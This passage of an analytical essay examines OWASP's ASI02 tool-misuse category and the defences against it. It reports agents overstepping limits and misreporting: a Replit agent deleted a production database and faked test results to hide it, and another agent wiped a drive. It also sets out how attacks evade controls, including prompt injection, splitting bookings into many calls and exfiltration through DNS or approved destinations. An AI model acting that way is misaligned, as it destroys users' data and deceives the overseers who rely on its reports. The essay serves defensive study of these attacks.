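OWASP's guide classifies this under T17 (Supply Chain Compromise). Sotiropoulos and colleagues use Amazon Q as their example of ASI02. They presumably mean the same incident, since they mention agents that turned legitimate tools to "destructive" ends. Each label describes a different stage of the attack. The attacker got in through the supply chain, and if the prompt had worked, the agent would have destroyed files with genuine commands. According to the guide, the prompt didn't work, so Amazon Q is an odd example of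 tool misuse. The evidence for ASI04 is stronger because the supply chain compromise succeeded.

Replit's coding agent created a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP's guide also classifies the incident as a supply chain problem, although its explanation mentions no compromised component. It attributes the incident to poor separation between test and production systems, unvalidated prompts and tools without a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do). In the Top 10, Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the case as an example of ASI10 (Rogue Agents), which covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

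The deletion alone would fit ASI02, because the agent had the access it needed and nobody wanted the database deleted. The Replit case differs from the D: drive case because the agent also gave false test results. Tighter permissions can contain an agent that deletes the wrong thing and reports it, but an agent that conceals the deletion undermines the records people would use to discover it. ASI10 therefore seems the better primary label, with ASI02 for the deletion.

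OWASP has also applied ASI02 to people who use an agent to attack others. Claw Times reports that OWASP's round-up for the first quarter of 2026 maps each of eight incidents to both the agentic list and the list for language-model applications. In one, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and related tools to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits against Mexican government agencies. The operation exposed about 150 GB of tax and voter data. OWASP's labels for this incident include ASI02, Excessive Agency and Sensitive Information Disclosure.

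ASI02 fits this case poorly. The attackers gave the instructions, so the agent did what its users intended. Neither the attackers nor any software they directed had a right to enter the agencies' systems. The use was "unintended" only by Anthropic, which supplied the model. If that is enough to qualify, ASI02 covers nearly any crime in which somebody uses an agent with tools, and the label would be of little help in securing a company's own agent.

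### Excessive Agency

Excessive Agency, the label that the Mexican case shares with many tool misuse incidents, comes from OWASP's Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes it as a vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output. Its main causes are excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. The email summariser that can delete messages has too much functionality, and if it deletes them without asking, it also has too much autonomy.

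Bhavsar and colleagues explain that ASI02 extends the defences for Excessive Agency to multi-step work in which an agent coordinates tools. They say Excessive Agency focuses on the model's autonomy, while ASI02 concerns the misuse of legitimate tools within an agent's plans and delegations. OWASP gives a similar reason in its guide for treating T2 separately: ordinary applications confine tool use to one session, whereas agents keep memories and can delegate to other agents. It also says that Excessive Agency partly covers T3 (Privilege Compromise), so the older entry overlaps with ASI03 too.

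Excessive Agency may be simpler to regard as a condition, and ASI02 as an event. While a summariser has an unnecessary delete function but hasn't used it, the company has Excessive Agency but no tool misuse. Conversely, the support agent that sends Lund the wrong contract may have only the tools and permissions its job requires. Better limits on the agent's powers would prevent many cases of ASI02, but they would prevent that one only if the company stopped letting the agent send contracts by itself.

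Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's LLM list. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who also sat on the review board for the agentic list, cites the new rank in a later press release by OWASP (2026). He calls Excessive Agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record "agree most clearly".

That record was new to the ranking. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers, programs that sort each incident into a category. Only 6,639 incidents had enough detail to sort, so about one in seven dropped out. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says the ranking was still based mainly on the practitioners' vote, and the incidents were used to test it.

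### Whether the overlaps matter

Several of OWASP's categories describe different parts of the same incident, so the number of ASI02 cases depends on how incidents are labeled. Suppose a company records 100 harmful tool calls, of which 60 began with an injected email and 40 were honest mistakes. If it labels them by cause, it has 60 cases of ASI01 and 40 of ASI02. If it labels them by what the agent did, it has 100 cases of ASI02. If it uses every label that fits, it has 160 labels for 100 incidents. A change in the ASI02 count from one year to the next might therefore reflect only a change in labeling method.

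The 2026 LLM list may already show the effect. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection, which kept first place, would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP explains that teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but the way incidents are labelled could also contribute. Public records often describe the harm in more detail than the cause, so a prompt injection in an email that causes a leak could easily count as a disclosure of sensitive information.

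The overlaps are defensible because OWASP presents the agentic list as a starting point for reducing risk, not as a way to assign every incident to exactly one entry. If the support agent's leaked billing history is listed under both ASI01 and ASI02, somebody securing the agent can see two repairs, a filter on tickets and a limit on the email tool, which may still hold if the filter fails.

This is convincing when people use the list to plan defences, but less so when they use it to count incidents. OWASP has begun counting incidents for its LLM list, whose 2026 edition also has expanded mappings to the agentic one. If OWASP tests the next agentic ranking against incidents in the same way, the choice of label will affect which risks appear near the top. The draft had a workable answer in pull request 730, where a case with two faults became "identity breach leading to tool misuse". An incident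 database with separate fields for cause and consequence could count Amazon Q once, as a supply-chain compromise aimed at tool misuse, and note that the misuse failed.

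## The recommended defences and what each can stop

ASI02 recommends eight mitigations. Velida's *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents* quotes all eight and applies them to Biotrackr, a personal project whose agent answers questions about the developer's own health data. The checklist from Bhavsar and colleagues includes the same eight and adds two scans, for injected instructions and for sensitive data in tool output. The mitigations act at different points in a tool call, from the permissions a developer grants beforehand to the record kept afterwards.

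### Permissions, credentials and tool names

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. OWASP recommends a profile for each tool that limits what data it can reach, how often it can run and which outside addresses it can contact. An email summariser, for example, could not send or delete messages. Least agency applies the same principle to autonomy. A company might let an agent prepare refunds but have a clerk issue them.

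Biotrackr's twelve tools can only read data. One fetches activity records for a range of dates and rejects any range over 365 days. The tool description given to the model includes this limit, but the tool's code enforces it. If an injected instruction leads the model to request 100 years of records, the request therefore fails.

Such profiles remove the unneeded permissions that many of the attack scenarios exploit, but they leave the ones the agent needs for its job. HelpDeskAI, for example, still has to look up customers and send email. Bhavsar and colleagues suggest that the bank whose agent copied out the holdings of its richest clients limit each lookup to one client from the manager's own list. An impostor with a manager's account could still look up that manager's clients one by one.

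Temporary credentials expire after use and work only in one user's session. They prevent an agent from keeping an administrator's token and using it later in a customer's session. They don't stop a bad call made while the token is valid, which is the typical ASI02 case. They can also interfere with recurring work. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from the user's inbox.

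The next check is whether the agent is calling the intended tool. OWASP recommends "fully qualified tool names and version pins", which tie a call to a particular version of a particular publisher's tool. If a name could refer to two tools, the system should refuse the call. These measures stop the agent from calling the look-alike `report` instead of `report_finance`. Pinning the version also helps against altered descriptions, provided the publisher can't change the description without changing the version. Biotrackr avoids the problem because its tools are fixed when the developer builds the program.

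OWASP adds that the system should validate a call's meaning as well as its syntax. This is much harder than comparing names, and it overlaps with the intent gate.

### The intent gate

An intent gate is a check outside the model that treats each proposed tool call as untrusted and tests its purpose and arguments before the call runs. The gate can also issue the short-lived credential for the call, so an agent that bypasses the gate has none to use.

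Checking arguments is routine programming. Checking purpose is harder because the gate needs something to compare the call with, such as the user's request or a written policy. If Ortiz opened the ticket, a gate that has this information can reject a lookup of Lund's record. The check helps less when a customer's administrator requests an upgrade by falsely claiming that a contract has been renewed, because the upgrade matches the request. For that case, Bhavsar and colleagues would require a confirmation token from the billing system, which the agent can't generate.

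A gate also checks only the calls that reach it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decisions can take effect and compares eight designs for controlling them. A gateway between the agent and its remote tools misses files that a coding agent edits directly and background processes that keep running after a call has ended. According to the paper's analysis, five of the 15 paths escape every design except one that works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Kernel monitoring observes nearly every action but not the content of the messages. The experiments covered only four of the paths, so much of the comparison rests on analysis.

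### Human approval

OWASP recommends human confirmation for high-impact actions such as deleting, transferring and publishing, with a preview of what the action would do. A preview naming the whole D: drive might have saved the developer who had only asked to clear a cache. The same mitigation calls for authentication of every tool call. In Biotrackr, each request carries a key, and revoking it disables all the tools at once. Checking the key confirms that a request came from the agent but does not assess whether the request is sensible.

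The usual objection to human approval is that people stop reading the requests. OWASP's threats guide lists this as a separate threat, T10 (Overwhelming Human in the Loop), in which attackers flood reviewers with decisions until they rush. Frontier Model Forum is concerned that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight".

Playbook 5 in OWASP's guide recommends automating low-risk approvals, limiting notifications and spreading the work among reviewers. This should help with obvious cases such as deleting a database. But it depends on sorting actions correctly by risk, and the two actions in the help-desk leak both look low-risk.

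### Five hundred seats and the usage budget

In T2's booking scenario, the agent reserves 500 seats instead of one. Suppose an airline tries several checks against this, with limits chosen only for illustration.

1. A type check requires the quantity to be an integer. It accepts 500.
2. A limit of nine seats per call blocks 500. The attacker switches to 55 calls for nine seats and one for five, which add up to 500, and all 56 calls pass.
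3. A budget of 18 seats per customer per day blocks the third call. The airline loses 18 seats instead of 500.

The budget has to count seats. ASI02 mentions ceilings on cost, rate and tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Velida suggests a ceiling of about 20 tool calls per conversation, which would still allow 180 seats at nine seats per call. Each call's seats must also be added to the count before the call runs, or 56 simultaneous calls could pass while the count is still zero.

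An attacker with ten accounts could also get 180 seats under the daily budget. A single budget for all customers would prevent that, but the attacker could then use it up and lock everyone else out. A teacher booking for a class of 30 would exceed the limits too, so the airline might send large bookings to a member of staff instead of rejecting them.

None of these limits depends on how many seats the customer wanted. An intent gate could compare the quantity in the call with the customer's request, which would catch an injected instruction that changed one seat to nine. If the customer is the attacker, the request and the call match, and the airline has to rely on its limits.

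Budgets are good at stopping runaway loops and slowing bulk extraction. They offer little protection against a single harmful call, such as one that deletes the only copy of a contract.

### Sandboxes, outbound connections and logs

OWASP recommends running tools in a sandbox that can connect only to approved network destinations. This would stop an agent from uploading files to an unknown server. It would stop the `ping` leak only if the restrictions also covered DNS lookups.

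Data can still leak to an approved destination. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested a coding agent that had to upload a status report while an injected instruction told it to include a secret. A strict sandbox blocked both the report and the secret. When a program outside the sandbox forwarded requests to the approved service, both got through. A filter that looked for complete lines from the secrets file missed the secret when the agent sent only its value. The tests were small and used a single model, but one counterexample is enough to show that approving a destination doesn't make the data sent there safe to share.

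OWASP's last recommendation is to keep immutable logs of every call and its parameters, and to monitor for unusual chains such as a database read followed by an external transfer. HelpDeskAI's leak fits that pattern, but so does its answer to an ordinary ticket. A useful alert would therefore have to check whether the email's recipient is the customer in the record.

The logs need to record the arguments as well as the tool names. In the booking example, a log without arguments would show one ordinary reservation. Biotrackr logs only the names, and Velida is wary of adding arguments that may contain health data. Even a complete log can't prevent misuse unless a person or program reads it in time to stop the next call.

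### What ASI02 added to the earlier guide

Most of these ideas were already in OWASP's threats guide. Its entry for T2 recommends validation before execution, rate limits, monitoring and logs. Playbook 3, which covers T2 and five other threats, goes into more detail.

| ASI02 mitigation | T2 or Playbook 3 | What ASI02 added or sharpened |
|---|---|---|
| Least agency and least privilege | Limits on which tools an agent can run | A profile for each tool, covering data, rate and destinations |
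| Temporary credentials | Just-in-time access, revoked after use | Credentials tied to a user's session |
| Validation of names and meaning | Signed tool definitions | Full names, pinned versions and refusal of ambiguous names |
| Intent gate | Validation before execution | A checkpoint that treats all model output as untrusted |
| Human approval | Approval for financial, medical and administrative functions | A preview, and approval for deleting, transferring and publishing |
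| Usage budgets | Rate limits and suspension for excessive use | Explicit ceilings on cost and tokens |
| Sandboxes and outbound limits | Containers cut off from the wider network | A list of approved destinations |
| Logs and monitoring | Logs of all calls and detection of command chaining | Immutable logs, which the guide requests in other playbooks |

The intent gate and the checks on tool names are the clearest additions. Elsewhere, Playbook 3 is sometimes more thorough. It recommends destroying a sandbox after each use and tracking the combined consumption of several agents, which would help if an attacker spread the 500 seats over several booking agents. OWASP updated the guide to match the Top 10, so some of the shared material may have come from the newer list.

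### How well limits on tool calls work

Neither OWASP's threats guide nor its resource page for the Top 10 gives figures for how well the mitigations work. The incidents OWASP cites are evidence only of the threat. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the OWASP lists useful for designing controls but "difficult to operationalize from a mitigating controls perspective". Cisco was promoting its own framework, but the criticism is fair for the intent gate, which OWASP describes in two sentences.

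Researchers have tested similar controls, mostly with AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel booking, Slack and office work. It plants malicious instructions in the data that tools return, then measures how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to an intent gate. A language model reads the user's task and writes rules about which tools the agent can call and with what arguments. Ordinary code then checks every call against those rules and blocks any call that matches none of them. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that involves posting a summary of recent emails to Slack. One email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The rules allow a Slack message to the user but no outgoing email, so the forwarding call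 fails and the agent finishes the summary.

The rules have to change as the agent learns what the task involves, so a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, compares each proposed set of rules with the old one. Changes that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect automatically, but changes that expand them need approval.

With GPT-4o as the model, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. According to Singh and Srinivasa, task completion without an attack fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, completion rose from 54.0% to 61.3%. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

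In these tests, the system approved every expansion of permissions automatically, so the results measure how well the model wrote the rules, not the protection gained by requiring approval. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, which may limit approval fatigue, though a reviewer in an experiment is probably more attentive than a tired employee.

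**Harmful combinations.** A common objection is that nobody can write rules for every harmful combination of calls. Progent partly avoids this by listing what is allowed, but allowed calls can still combine harmfully. Benchmark scores can miss such gaps. In the banking tests in *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, attack success fell from 46.5% to zero with one model and from 44.1% to zero with another. Yet injected instructions still diverted payments to payees the system already knew, and the benchmark's score did not count these diversions.

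One alternative is to track where data came from. CaMeL, a design that Frontier Model Forum describes, turns the user's request into a restricted program and follows each piece of data through it. Such a system could detect that the text of an email to Ortiz came from Lund's record. Singh and Srinivasa report that CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

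Frontier Model Forum also discusses a simpler rule, that no single agent should have private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally at the same time. This blocks many leaks without a list of bad combinations. But a help-desk agent normally needs all three, and the rule doesn't prevent accidental deletion.

**Lost usefulness.** Strict controls reduce an agent's usefulness by widely varying amounts. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent that plans its tool calls before reading outside data, with and without restrictions on where data could flow. The restrictions eliminated the last four successful attacks, leaving none in 949 runs, but cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. Many plans failed because they passed untrusted tool output as an argument to a more trusted tool, which users often want an agent to do. *ActGov* (2026) identifies the same difficulty in AgentDyn, a newer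 benchmark where agents often have to read outside data to find the right target for an action.

A simpler control, having a model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts, may give much of the benefit. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalysed AgentDojo runs that used this filter. Attack success was 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, against 67.1% without a defence. Shi and colleagues found that the same kind of filter made the agent less useful, so its effect on usefulness is unsettled. It still seems a sensible place to start for a company with a short list of tools.

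Newer models have made the benefit of such controls harder to measure. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models resisted every attack in a small banking test without any defence. A strict list of known payees therefore had no successful attacks to prevent, though it did block some harmful calls that the models attempted. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%. *Sapien* (2026) separates the effect of the rules from the model's own resistance by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent and checking whether the rules allow any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal.

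Most published scores also come from fixed attacks, while a real attacker can study the defence and adapt. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks broke eight defences against indirect injection, succeeding more than half the time. Toyoda and colleagues found only one published adaptive test of rule-based controls on tool calls. Progent withstood it, but the test used a single attack template.
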